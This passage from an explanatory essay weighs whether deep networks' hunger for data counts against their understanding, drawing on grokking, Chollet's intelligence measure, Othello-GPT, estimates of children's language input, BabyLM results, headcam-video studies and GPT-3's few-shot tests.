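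The classical picture wrongly predicted that large networks with enough capacity to memorise their training sets would do badly on new cases. The philosopher David Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, reviews the experiments that contradicted this. In 2017 Zhang and colleagues showed that ordinary image networks could learn completely random labels perfectly, yet the same networks generalised well when the labels were real. Later experiments found *double descent*, in which a network's error on new cases falls as the network grows, rises around the size at which it can just fit the whole training set, then falls again. Freeborn suggests that the usual training methods may favour simpler and more stable solutions. A network's capacity is therefore a poor guide to how strong its prior is, and the argument about priors does not depend on the prediction about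 size.

A critic could accept all this and reply that understanding consists in having a good prior. Lake and colleagues came close to this view when they said that people never start from scratch. But this reply changes the claim, which was that the network still lacks knowledge of its subject after training. A weak prior means only that the network lacks that knowledge before training, just as a newborn lacks knowledge of chess.

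### Mars and a clock with 113 hours

Freeborn's own experiments include a system that learned from few examples. He trained two versions of a small system on some of Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars: 12 dates when the planet stood opposite the Sun, and 10 other angle measurements. The first version fitted a curve to Mars's position in the sky over time. It captured real regularities, including the loops that Mars appears to make against the stars, but it did not produce an orbit. The second version could only adjust the numbers that describe an elliptical orbit around the Sun. It arrived at a period of 687.05 days and an eccentricity (how far an ellipse departs from a circle) of 0.096. The modern values are about 687 days and 0.093.

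That is a lot to learn from so few observations, but Freeborn had supplied the ellipse, the position of the Sun and Kepler's law for the planet's changing speed. He asks how much credit belongs to the learned numbers and how much to the structure he built around them. He concludes that the whole system has a limited understanding, conditional on those assumptions. A pocket calculator is a more extreme case, since it adds correctly without any examples. Both systems need so few examples because their designers built in what they already knew.

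Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) provide the best evidence for the opposite case, a slow learner that ends with a general method. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, they trained a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, on addition modulo 113, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 113. For example, 55 + 71 = 126, which gives 13. There are 12,769 pairs of numbers from 0 to 112, and the network trained repeatedly on 30 per cent of them, about 3,830. It soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training set, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call such a delayed jump *grokking*. By then the network had processed about 38 million examples, counting repeats, while a person could learn the task from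 the definition alone.

Nanda and colleagues then worked out how the trained network does the sum. It represents each number as a position on a circle, like an hour on a clock with 113 hours. The number 55 is at 55/113 of a full turn and 71 is at 71/113. Adding the two turns gives 126/113, which is the same position as 13/113. The network carries out this addition with the school formulas for the sine and cosine of a sum, and gives every possible answer *c* a score:

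score(*c*) = cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer. But with *k* = 1, the wrong answer 14 would score 0.998, almost as much as the right answer, 13. The network avoids this problem by using five circles and adding up their scores. Successive numbers lie 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 places apart on these circles. If all five count equally, 13 scores 5 and 14 scores about −2.

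The researchers tested this account by removing parts of the network's output. Removing any one of the five circles greatly increased the error measure. Removing everything except the five circles cut it by 70 per cent, so the network's other computations had been slightly hindering it.

They also tracked the method as it formed. The circles took shape between passes 1,400 and 9,400, while the network was still failing on new pairs. Its score on those pairs jumped only afterwards, as the memorised answers faded. *Weight decay*, a rule that pulls every weight towards zero during training, pushed the network towards the general method, which takes smaller weights than memorising does. Without weight decay or a similar penalty, the network never got past memorising. Weight decay therefore acted as a prior in favour of simple solutions, though a weak one that took thousands of passes to work.

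Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe the change as a move from rote memorisation to "principled understanding". The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that grokking also occurs beyond algorithmic tasks and presents it as a competition between a memorising and a generalising mechanism. Networks can also do modular addition by a second, less familiar procedure, discussed in *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) and nicknamed "Pizza" to distinguish it from the "Clock".

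The experiment shows that a learner that needs a lot of data can end up with a general method, but not that such learners usually do. Modular addition has a simple, exact rule, and each number occurred in dozens of training pairs. If the researchers had left out one number entirely, the network would have had no way to learn its place on the circles, while a person who knows the rule would have had no trouble with it. Freeborn cites work by Nikankin and colleagues, who in 2025 looked inside language models doing ordinary arithmetic. They found neither memorised sums nor the general rule, but a collection of rules of thumb that together gave many right answers. Both kinds of network had trained on far more examples than a person would need, and researchers had to inspect their workings to find out which had learned a general method.

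### Intelligence as efficiency

A different way to defend the critics is to treat efficient learning as valuable in itself, whatever it shows about the result. François Chollet (2019) took this approach in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He argued that skill alone tells us little about a system, because its developers can "buy" skill with unlimited training data or by building in knowledge of the task. He therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, given its priors, its experience and how much each task requires it to generalise. Without the averaging over tasks and other weights, the core of his formula is a ratio:

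generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Chollet bases these quantities on the lengths of computer programs, but invented units can show the effect. Suppose three learners reach the same skill on the same task. Anna starts with 10 units of priors and needs 90 units of experience. Ben has the same priors but needs 890 units of experience. Clara starts with 890 units of priors and needs 10 units of experience. Anna is nine times as efficient as Ben or Clara. Clara needed the fewest examples, but she gets no credit under the formula for what she knew at the start.

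If we accept the definition, then when a child and a network have the same priors and earlier experience, the one that needs more data to learn is less intelligent.

A critic of deep learning who relies on this definition would also have to defend its assumptions. It considers the range of tasks that humans can do, and Chollet's test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), assumes priors close to those he thinks people are born with. He counts an inborn talent for learning how to learn as part of intelligence, so he doesn't subtract it along with the other priors. He doesn't claim that his is the one true definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in the form of a dialogue, grants that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion can be reduced to it. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, nevertheless defines artificial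 general intelligence as a system that can match people's learning efficiency.

Chollet's definition of intelligence measures how a learner acquires a skill. It doesn't mention understanding or specify what the finished skill is like. A retired engineer who now learns slowly may still understand bridges perfectly well. On Chollet's view, needing a lot of data is a real shortcoming, but a network could have it whether or not it understands what it has learned.

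### More direct evidence

Testing for understanding requires a definition of it. Freeborn proposes a deliberately modest one that doesn't depend on the number of training examples. On this definition, a system understands some property of a thing if it contains an adequate model of some aspect of that thing, the model tracks the property without having memorised it, stable links connect the model to the thing, and the system can use the model to work out the property.

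One of the two ways Freeborn suggests to rule out memorisation is to change features that should make no difference and see whether the answers stay the same. The altered Breakout games and the irrelevant sentences that Jia and Liang added to reading passages are tests of this kind, and they are far more direct evidence about understanding than hours of practice. Someone has to decide which features should make no difference, though, and Freeborn accepts that the choice depends on what one wants to know.

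His other test concerns compression. A table of all 12,769 sums modulo 113 takes about 87,000 bits, and a table for a larger modulus would take more, whereas the rule fits on one line. The description of a system that has found the rule hardly grows with the number of examples. But compression alone is not enough, because an image network that identifies cows by the grass behind them has also found a short rule, and it will fail with a cow on a beach.

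Researchers can also look for the model inside the network. Freeborn's main example is Othello-GPT, which Li and colleagues trained to predict the next move in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves. The network never received the rules or a picture of the board. The researchers trained a *probe*, a second, small network, to read the board position from the first network's internal activity. The probe was wrong about as few as 2 per cent of the squares, while probes of an untrained network failed.

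This showed that the network contained the information, but it might not have been using it. So the researchers altered the network's internal activity until the probe indicated a different position. The network then predicted moves that would be legal in the new position, even when no real game could have led to it. That is hard to explain if the network had only memorised which moves tend to follow which.

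Freeborn concludes that deep learning systems often do understand some things, but that their understanding is *fractured*, a patchwork of rules that each work in a limited region. Training easily finds such patchworks and, once the error is low, does little to replace them with something more unified. This would explain how a network can contain a good model of one thing and still fail at a slightly different task. Some critics will find his definition too weak because it doesn't require knowledge of causes, which Pearl would insist on. Freeborn leaves causal understanding for others to develop.

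### Fair tests

A system can also fail a test of an ability it has. In *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone borrowed a distinction from linguistics between *competence*, which is what a system knows, and *performance*, which is what it does on a given occasion. A person who cannot follow a very long sentence may still know the grammar. Firestone argued that researchers should be equally careful with machines, and should give humans and machines the same task under comparable constraints before concluding that either lacks an ability.

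In *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, Shalom Lappin (2026) reports a case in which two examples in the prompt made a large difference. In 2022, Lakretz and colleagues found that several language models did worse than chance on sentences like "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are for his car", where "holds" has to agree with "man". People generally do better. Andrew Lampinen pointed out that the people had received instructions and the models had not. When he put two example sentences in the prompt, a fairly small model, a version of Chinchilla with 7 billion weights, did at least as well as people, so the original failure was weak evidence of what the models knew.

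A high test score can also be misleading evidence of understanding. In *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (2023), Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer describe a test of reasoning about arguments on which the language model BERT scored close to humans. Other researchers found that words such as "not" gave away many of the answers. When they removed these clues, BERT did no better than guessing. Lappin sees a similar problem in tests of whether one sentence follows from another, where models score well on material like their training data and much worse on anything else.

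In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (2021), the philosopher Cameron Buckner discussed deep learning's need for data as one of four common charges against it, and argued that the comparisons behind these charges are biased. In his view, critics tend to hold networks to an idealised standard that people don't meet, and to overlook much of the experience that people bring to a task. This challenges the argument's first premise, that networks need far more examples than people do. If Buckner is right, the gap is smaller than it looks, but counting the examples differently would still not account for a network's failure when someone moves the paddle in a game it has learned.

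Mitchell and Krakauer don't think researchers agree on what they are testing for. They cite a 2022 survey that asked 480 language-processing researchers whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some nontrivial sense. About half said yes and half said no. Mitchell and Krakauer suggest that there may be several kinds of understanding. The human kind relies on compact concepts and knowledge of causes, and it works well where data are scarce. Large statistical models may have another kind, suited to problems with a huge record of past cases. If "understanding" means only the human kind, then a lasting need for vast amounts of data does count against a network, because learning from little data is part of what the word means. The critics would then be relying on a definition rather than using the need for data as evidence of something else.

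## How much data do people learn from?

Buckner argued that critics of deep learning overlook much of the experience that people bring to a task. Including that experience requires estimating how many words people encounter, how much they take in through their senses, and how much evolution contributes. Other researchers have instead trained networks on roughly the data that a child gets.

### Words

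The psychologist Michael Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, worked out rough upper and lower limits on how many words people hear and read. At most, the people around a child produce about a million words a month, or 60 million by the age of 5 and about 200 million by 20. Someone who also reads two or three books a week adds about 10 million words a year and may reach 400 million by 20. Some children hear only about 100,000 words a month, or 6 million by the age of 5 and, without reading, about 30 million by 20. Frank points out that even these children can learn the rules of a new board game at school.

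In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), its host Dwarkesh Patel assumes that people hear and read about 2,000 words an hour, and arrives at about 200 million by adulthood. He puts the training data of the most advanced language models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. This is a rough figure, because many companies keep the size of their training sets secret. Dividing the one by the other gives the following ratios:

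| Words a person meets by adulthood | Model trained on 10 trillion tokens | Model trained on 100 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 30 million (little speech, no reading) | 330,000 times as much | 3.3 million times as much |
| 200 million (Patel's estimate) | 50,000 times | 500,000 times |
| 400 million (a keen reader) | 25,000 times | 250,000 times |

Patel calls the difference "close to a million fold", which is the upper end of the range for his typical person. A difference that large would require a model trained on 200 trillion tokens. The human totals would be somewhat higher if counted in tokens, but that hardly matters for differences this large.

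Such comparisons quickly become outdated. According to the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Brains over Bots* (2025), a person who learned language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years. At a million words a month, that is about 1.1 trillion words. This is close to the amount used to train a large model in 2022, but far below Patel's figures for 2026.

Frank suspects part of the apparent gap comes from the tests, because children usually get simple tasks and plenty of help, while models often get hard ones. But he expects a gap to remain under fairer conditions. Adults pass most of the tests researchers give to language models, and no adult has heard or read anywhere near as much language as those models train on.

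### Sights and sounds

These ratios count only words. Patel estimates that everything a person sees, hears and feels before adulthood would bring the total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. If we take 10 to 100 billion, a model trained on 10 to 100 trillion tokens has had between 100 and 10,000 times as much data as a person.

Yann LeCun got a very different result in 2024 by counting raw bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun assumed that the two optic nerves carry about 20 million bytes a second. That makes roughly 10^15 bytes, some fifty times as much as all the text used to train the largest language models of the time, whereas counting words gives the model far more data than an adult. There is no agreed way to convert visual input into units comparable with words. Much of that input is also repetitive, since a room looks nearly the same from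 one second to the next.

Patel replies that people who are born deaf or blind miss much of this sensory data but are just as intelligent as everyone else. Hu, Mueller and colleagues (2024) also note in *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* that blind children learn language largely without trouble, although they cite research that links seeing what words refer to with faster learning. Patel adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words. He gives no figure for this, and a deaf child who grows up among signers may well see as much language as other children hear.

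The argument from blindness is stronger. It shows that a person can do without the billions of tokens that would come through the eyes. But it doesn't show that sensory experience is unimportant, because a blind child still hears, moves about and handles things, and other people talk to the child about them.

Driving is a fairer comparison in this respect, since both the learner and the car rely mainly on vision. A teenager needs about 20 hours of practice. Patel estimates that, even counting the sixteen years of everyday experience before that, the teenager has had a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of the data that Waymo and Tesla needed for their self-driving cars. He doesn't show how he arrived at this estimate.

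### Evolution as an earlier round of training

If evolution was an earlier phase of training, as some defenders of deep learning argue, it is unfair to start counting at birth.

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains* (2019) that most animal behaviour comes from innate wiring and not from clever learning. A colt can walk within hours of birth and spiders are born ready to hunt, when they have had hardly any experience to learn from.

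Zador also calculated that the genome is too small to list the brain's connections. The human brain has about 10^11 neurons with at least a thousand connections each, or 10^14 connections in all. Specifying which of the 10^11 neurons a connection leads to takes log₂(10^11), or about 37 bits, so the complete wiring takes about 3.7 × 10^15 bits. The genome has about 3 billion letters of four kinds, so each letter carries two bits and the whole genome carries about 6 billion. Even if it described nothing but the brain, it would be too small by a factor of about 600,000. Zador called this the *genomic bottleneck* and concluded that the genome must contain rules for wiring up a brain instead of a list of connections.

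Patel uses the same kind of calculation against the claim that evolution did the pretraining. He puts the genome at 3 gigabytes, of which 1 to 2 per cent codes for proteins, whereas the weights of the most advanced models take up terabytes. The genome is closer to 0.75 gigabytes at two bits per letter, which strengthens his objection. He thinks evolution probably found good settings for the learning process, including what the brain optimizes for as it learns. If so, the equivalent of training the weights would still have to happen within a lifetime.

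This is a good objection to the idea that infants inherit something like trained weights, but they could still inherit a strong prior, because a rule can be much shorter than the list of weights it constrains. For example, a layer of an image network might turn a picture of 200 × 200 pixels into a map of the same size. If every pixel has its own connection to every point on the map, the layer has 1.6 billion weights. If each point instead depends only on the 3 × 3 pixels around it, and all points share the same weights, the layer has nine. The designer can write this rule in a line of code that contains no trained weights, yet it leaves the network far less to learn.

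A small genome could therefore save a lot of experience. At an error rate of 5 per cent, each inherited bit that correctly halves the set of hypotheses lowers the sufficient number of examples in the sample bound by about 14, so a thousandth of the genome could save over 80 million examples. How much infants inherit in this form is an open question. Frank mentions that they may have innate knowledge of objects, agents and events, or constraints on brain structure that make such knowledge quick to learn.

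Patel has another objection, which does not depend on the size of the genome. Even if pretraining makes up for evolution, pretrained models still need a lot of data for each additional skill. He writes that AI companies use hundreds of human experts per skill to produce example solutions and grading criteria. The model then attempts each practice task hundreds or thousands of times, while a student might do it once or twice. An educated person does not need a hundred professors to learn another programming language. This comparison counts examples of the new task after pretraining, and evolution does not explain the difference. But it covers only skills that companies train into the weights, not what a model can learn from its prompt.

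### A game without familiar objects

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Rachit Dubey and colleagues measured how much people's existing knowledge helps them with a new task. They built a simple game in which the player climbs ladders and avoids hazards to reach a goal. Then they redrew it in several ways and asked other people to play the new versions. In one, plain coloured blocks replaced the ladders, spikes and other objects, so an object's appearance no longer showed its purpose. In others, objects were hard to tell from the background, or objects of the same kind looked different from each other.

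People finished the original game in about two minutes. In a version without most of the visual clues, they needed more than twenty. Some very general expectations were critical, including that objects matter more than the background and that things that look alike behave alike.

The experiment supports the objection that people and untrained networks do not start from the same point, which Lake and colleagues had already accepted as part of their own argument. It also makes it harder to treat a person's few minutes of practice as all the experience needed to learn a game.

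But it doesn't fully explain the difference. Losing familiar objects made people about ten times slower, while the DQN had nearly 500 times as much practice at Frostbite as the professional gamer and still played far worse. The two games are too different to calculate exactly how much of the gap remains, and Dubey's players kept much of their knowledge, including what a video game is and that pressing keys moves a figure. They were also adults, so the experiment can't show how much of their advantage was innate rather than learned.

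### Language models on a child's share of words

Another way to compare people with networks is to train a network on about as much language as a child gets and see what it learns. *Call for Papers -- The BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Choshen and colleagues, 2023) announced a contest of this kind, which has been held every year since. Entrants train a language model on at most 100 million words, which is more than most 13-year-olds have heard, or on at most 10 million in a harder category. According to the organisers' page, the 2022 model Chinchilla was trained on over 10,000 words for every word a 13-year-old has heard.

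The organisers provide a collection of text, though since 2024 entrants may put together their own. About 29 million of the 100 million words in the 2024 collection come from recorded conversations with children, 26 million from children's books, 20 million from film subtitles and 15 million from a simplified Wikipedia. Most of the rest is conversation between adults.

The main grammar test, BLiMP, consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would get 50 per cent right. The winner in 2024, GPT-BERT, got 86.1 per cent right after training on 100 million words, 2.5 points below the human score. After training on 10 million words, an amount many children have heard by the age of 5, it got 81.2 per cent right.

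GPT-BERT learned by predicting the next word in some passages and filling in blanked-out words in others. Hu and colleagues compared the entries' methods statistically and found that built-in assumptions from linguistics were associated with an average score about 7 points lower. So if children do owe their efficiency to a linguistic prior, researchers have not yet learned how to build it into a network.

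The results for knowledge of the world were much poorer. A test called EWoK checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to whichever of two statements makes more sense in a given situation, based on everyday knowledge about things like physical objects and other people. Most models scored close to 50 per cent, the score expected from guessing, and the best, GPT-BERT, scored 58.4 per cent. Many teams had originally reported 60 to 70 per cent, probably because of how the scoring software handled ties. Hu and colleagues suggest that the training text may not contain this knowledge, or that the networks learn regularities of language more easily than relations between concepts.

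A limit on the number of words doesn't limit how often a model trains on them. In 2024 the entries that used more computation scored better, and the best ones tended to go through their text many times. Since 2025 a model in the larger category may train on at most a billion words including repeats, which usually means ten passes over 100 million. The organisers consider hundreds of repetitions implausible for a child. Even ten passes give the model an advantage over a child, as does written text, because the model doesn't have to pick out words in a stream of sound.

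With the new limit, no entry in the 100-million-word category of 2025 beat the organisers' own models, which used the previous winner's design. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, report that some small models still did about as well on the grammar pairs as a version of Meta's Llama with 70 billion weights. They did less well at pragmatics, which concerns what a speaker means in context. Askari and colleagues tested whether models notice when someone breaks the usual rules of conversation, for example by being irrelevant, and found that models trained on 100 million words fell well short of children.

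The models also showed no robust in-context learning. The organisers had wanted to test them with instructions or examples in the prompt, but still had to fine-tune them for some tasks. Charpentier and colleagues cite earlier work that found the internal mechanism behind in-context learning develops only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. That is at least six times as much language as Frank's keen reader meets by the age of 20, and children learn new games from a short explanation long before that age.

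Frank suggested that children may also learn faster because they can see and touch what people are talking about, and because adults talk with them and adapt to them. The contest tested both ideas, with one category that allowed pictures alongside the text and another that allowed feedback from a larger language model acting as a teacher. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, report that no entry with pictures beat the organisers' models and no entry with a teacher beat the text-only ones. The organisers dropped both as separate categories for 2026. This is weak evidence against Frank's suggestions, because very few teams entered, captioned photographs are unlike a child's surroundings, and a language model that marks stories is a poor substitute for a parent.

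The workshop for the 2026 round is in late October, but entrants' papers from September suggest that the pattern has not changed much. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) describes a model that scored 59.54 per cent on EWoK, the highest result in the 100-million-word category at the time of writing but only about a point above the best of 2024. It beat the organisers' version of GPT-2, a simple language model, on eight of nine tests. The exception was Global PIQA, a test of physical common sense that the organisers had kept hidden until shortly before the deadline, according to *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026). A second version of the model showed no reliable relation between the order in which it learned words and the order in which children learn them.

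The good results on grammar extend to French. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) presents a model trained only on French, within the same limit of 100 million words. The model chose the grammatical sentence in 85.97 per cent of pairs in a test of Quebec French.

### Through a child's eyes

Text alone cannot teach a network to recognise the things that words refer to. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024), Wai Keen Vong and colleagues studied how this can be learned, using 61 hours of video from a camera worn on one child's head. The child was recorded weekly from the age of 6 months to 25 months. According to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Teaching AI to learn language like a human child* (2024), the recordings contain about a quarter of a million words, counting repeats. If the child was awake for twelve hours a day, they cover about 1 per cent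 of the child's waking hours in that period.

The network turned each video frame and each utterance into a list of numbers. Training adjusted the weights so that a frame and an utterance from the same moment got similar lists, while those from different moments got dissimilar ones. Over many scenes, the list for the word "ball" became more similar to the lists for frames with a ball in them, because the rest of the scene varied. In the test, the network was given a word and four frames and had to pick the frame that showed the object. It was right about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

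Vong told a reporter that the network had no built-in clues about how language works, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Learns Words From a Human Baby’s Perspective, Using Headcam Footage*. Brenden Lake, the senior researcher, had argued in earlier papers that networks lack the rich starting point people have. He now said, "It seems we can get more with just learning than commonly thought."

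The result is limited to names of visible objects. *A Camera-Wearing Baby Taught an AI to Learn Words* reports that even among these, the network did well on "sand" and "car" but no better than guessing, or worse, on "hand" and "room". Lake acknowledged that children don't find the same words easy or hard. The test frames also came from the same child's recordings, so they showed rooms and toys that the network had been trained on.

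Networks can learn a good deal about what things look like from this kind of video without any words. Emin Orhan and Lake trained networks on 200 hours of one child's recordings for *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases* (2024). The best networks averaged about 70 per cent of the performance of a strong network trained on ImageNet. Recordings from two other children gave similar results. The networks learned broad categories, such as kinds of object, but had trouble with finer detail.

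Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *EgoBabyVLM*, tried to connect words with sights on a larger scale. They trained two kinds of network, one similar to Vong's and one that learns to write captions, on 863 hours of video from the cameras of 31 children aged 6 to 30 months. Their test has more than 3,700 items, and guessing would score about 50 per cent. In some items the network must choose the picture that matches a word, and in others the picture that matches a sentence. The words range from common to rare in the network's own training data.

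The first kind of network scored 53.6 per cent and the second 50.5. When the researchers trained the same designs on a similar number of captioned photographs, the scores rose to 66.5 and 61.9. Large models trained on far more data from the web scored between 79 and 93, so networks can do well on the test.

Lin and colleagues blame the loose connection between what infants see and what they hear. A caption describes its photograph, while a parent may talk about lunch as the child looks at the cat. To measure this, they used an existing network to rate how well each utterance fitted the picture at that moment, then compared the ratings with those of randomly matched pairs. On a scale from 0 (no different from random pairs) to 1, the captioned photographs scored 0.916 and the infants' video 0.012.

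They also retrained the first network after giving some of the photographs the wrong captions. With half the captions wrong, its score fell only from 66.5 to 64.6. With three quarters wrong it was still 61.2, and it dropped to the level of guessing only when all of them were wrong. A network can therefore learn despite many mismatched pairs if a fair number of the rest match closely. Apparently, either infants' video offers too few closely matched pairs, or the five or so words of a typical utterance describe too little of the scene.

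The same recordings were enough for a network to learn some grammar. Trained only on the transcripts, it scored 72.9 per cent on tests of grammar and 71.8 on tests of which word fits a sentence, where guessing gives 50. Both scores fell slightly when the researchers added the video. The network had learned a fair amount about which words go together but very little about what they refer to.

Lin and colleagues call it a paradox that infants learn so well from similar input, but infants get far more of it. The 863 hours of recordings from 31 children come to about 28 hours each, while a child of 30 months has been awake for something like 11,000 hours. The recordings also leave out touch and the child's own intentions, and the networks had no special means of following a parent's gaze or pointing, or of connecting a word with something that happened a few seconds earlier. Infants may succeed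 because they learn better from the same data or because they have more and better data, and an experiment on recordings of this length cannot distinguish between these explanations.

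## What did few-shot learning in language models change?

OpenAI's GPT-3 could often pick up a task from examples in the prompt, but it had been trained on 300 billion tokens. If each token counts as a word, that is about 1,500 times as many words as a typical person hears and reads by adulthood. Language models trained on about as many words as a child encounters could not reliably pick up tasks this way.

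*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, May 2020) presented GPT-3. The paper started from the critics' own comparison, that people can generally do a new language task after a few examples or a simple instruction, while the language systems of the time needed thousands or tens of thousands of examples. It called this a sign of a "conceptual limitation" in current techniques.

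### A prompt in place of a training set

GPT-3 is a transformer with 175 billion weights. It learned by predicting the next token in a huge collection of text, about four fifths of it from web pages and the rest from books and Wikipedia. Nobody labelled this text or divided it into tasks.

Brown and colleagues put all the information about each task in the prompt, instead of taking the usual next step of fine-tuning the model on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. The zero-shot prompt contained only an instruction, such as to translate a sentence into French. The one-shot prompt also contained one worked example, and the few-shot prompt contained as many as would fit into 2,048 tokens, usually between 10 and 100. The model's weights did not change, so it kept nothing of the task once the prompt was gone. Brown and colleagues considered the one-shot condition, and sometimes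 the zero-shot one, the fairest comparison with people.

They trained eight models, the smallest with 125 million weights, on the same 300 billion tokens, so any difference between the models comes from their size and not from the amount of data. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of them on three tests. In LAMBADA, the model supplies the missing last word of a passage. In Natural Questions, it answers factual questions without looking anything up. In HellaSwag, it chooses the most sensible ending to a story or a set of instructions.

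| Weights | LAMBADA, zero-shot | LAMBADA, few-shot | Natural Questions, zero-shot | Natural Questions, few-shot | HellaSwag, zero-shot | HellaSwag, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 42.7 | 22.0 | 0.6 | 1.7 | 33.7 | 33.5 |
| 2.7 billion | 67.1 | 78.1 | 6.0 | 13.2 | 62.8 | 62.9 |
| 13 billion | 72.5 | 81.3 | 7.8 | 21.0 | 70.9 | 71.3 |
| 175 billion | 76.2 | 86.4 | 14.6 | 29.9 | 78.9 | 79.3 |

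Larger models did better on all three tests, but examples helped the largest model on only two. They doubled its score on Natural Questions and made no real difference on HellaSwag. On LAMBADA, they helped by showing that the answer had to be a single word that ends the passage. The smallest model, however, did much worse on LAMBADA with examples than without. Even the largest did slightly worse on it with one example than with none, perhaps because one was not enough to make the pattern clear.

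The LAMBADA scores also bear on the forecast that progress would stall. Other researchers had noticed that doubling the size of a language model had recently gained only 1.5 percentage points on this test, and concluded that adding ever more hardware and data was "not the path forward". The best earlier score was 68.0. Some LAMBADA passages were in GPT-3's training text, but excluding them changed its score by no more than half a per cent.

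The most direct evidence on how many examples a model needs for a new task comes from SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language tasks. With fewer than eight examples per task, or fewer than 64 in all, GPT-3 beat the overall score of BERT-Large, an earlier language model that had been fine-tuned on 125,000 examples from the collection. The comparison is uneven because GPT-3 had several hundred times as many weights, and the best fine-tuned model remained far ahead of both. Still, GPT-3 did a range of new tasks reasonably well after about as many examples as a patient teacher might give a person.

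### Tasks it could and could not pick up

GPT-3 did no better than chance on one of the eight SuperGLUE tasks, which was to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. With 32 examples in the prompt, it was right 49.4 per cent of the time, where guessing gives 50. Brown and colleagues tried several wordings of the prompt, and none worked well. BERT-Large scored 69.6 per cent after fine-tuning, so a much smaller network could beat chance when its weights were adjusted for the task.

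"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" also reports tests on invented word puzzles that were unlikely to occur in ordinary text. In one, the model had to recover a word from a string like "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n". GPT-3 got 8 per cent of these right with no examples, 45 per cent with one and 67 per cent with a hundred. But neither GPT-3 nor any of the smaller models could learn to read a word spelled backwards. GPT-3 got fewer than 1 in 200 of these right even with a hundred examples.

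A person would need only one or two examples to see what to do with a reversed word. GPT-3 had a handicap that people don't, because it reads text in tokens that often contain several letters. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on artificial intelligence, blames this for much of the model's trouble with the word puzzles. So the failure may have more to do with how text enters the model than with its ability to learn a rule.

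GPT-3's results in arithmetic were mixed. With examples in the prompt, it got all of the two-digit additions right, 80 per cent of the three-digit ones, about 25 per cent with four digits and under 10 per cent with five. It had not just memorised the answers, since a search of the training text found only 17 of the 2,000 three-digit additions in the test. Many of its mistakes were ones a schoolchild might make, such as forgetting to carry a one. But someone who understands addition can add longer numbers by the same method, even if they slip more often. GPT-3's scores fell so steeply that it probably had only part of the method, or could not apply it reliably. Branwen found that putting commas in the numbers markedly improved its five-digit addition, which suggests that encoding the text as tokens hid some of its ability here too.

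### What is a whatpu?

Marcus had argued that deep learning had no way to learn an abstraction from a verbal definition, and he used the made-up word "schmister" to illustrate how easily people do this. Brown and colleagues tested a very similar ability in GPT-3. Their prompt defined a "whatpu" as a small, furry animal native to Tanzania and gave a human-written sentence about seeing some very cute whatpus on a trip to Africa. It then defined another invented word and asked GPT-3 to write a sentence using it.

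The next word was "farduddle", defined as jumping up and down really fast. GPT-3 wrote a sentence about a game of tag in which the narrator's little sister got excited and "started doing these crazy farduddles". Each round was added to the prompt, so later words followed several examples of the exercise, but each new word was defined only once. In GPT-3's sentences, a "yalubalu" (a vegetable that looks like a big pumpkin) came from a garden and was delicious. A "Burringo" (a car with very fast acceleration) was kept in the family garage, and the father drove it to work. A "Gigamuru" (a Japanese musical instrument) was a gift from an uncle, and the narrator loved to play it at home.

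The last word was a verb, and to "screeg" something meant to swing a sword at it. In GPT-3's sentence, two people "screeghed at each other for several minutes" and then went out for ice cream. The spelling is odd, and the "at" is unnecessary because the definition already includes it. But the verb is in the past tense, and the sentence could describe a fight with toy swords.

Brown and colleagues produced all of these in one sitting, without omitting or retrying any. They judged every sentence correct or plausible and concluded that GPT-3 was at least proficient at using new words.

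After seeing one definition, and without any practice, GPT-3 used a new noun like other nouns and added an ending to a new verb. By contrast, the networks that Lake and Baroni had tested three years earlier usually could not use a new word in a new combination unless they had practised it in many others. Marcus's claim about definitions no longer held, at least for this exercise.

The test was small and informal, though, with five sentences, no score and no comparison group, and the people judging the sentences had built the model. It was also less demanding than Marcus's example. Anyone who learns what a schmister is can work out that a particular sister will stop being one on her twenty-first birthday. Writing an acceptable sentence with "Burringo" requires only knowing that it is a car, and GPT-3's sentence would work just as well if a Burringo were slow. Brown and colleagues did not ask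 GPT-3 what would happen if a Burringo raced an ordinary car.

### Two doubts in the paper itself

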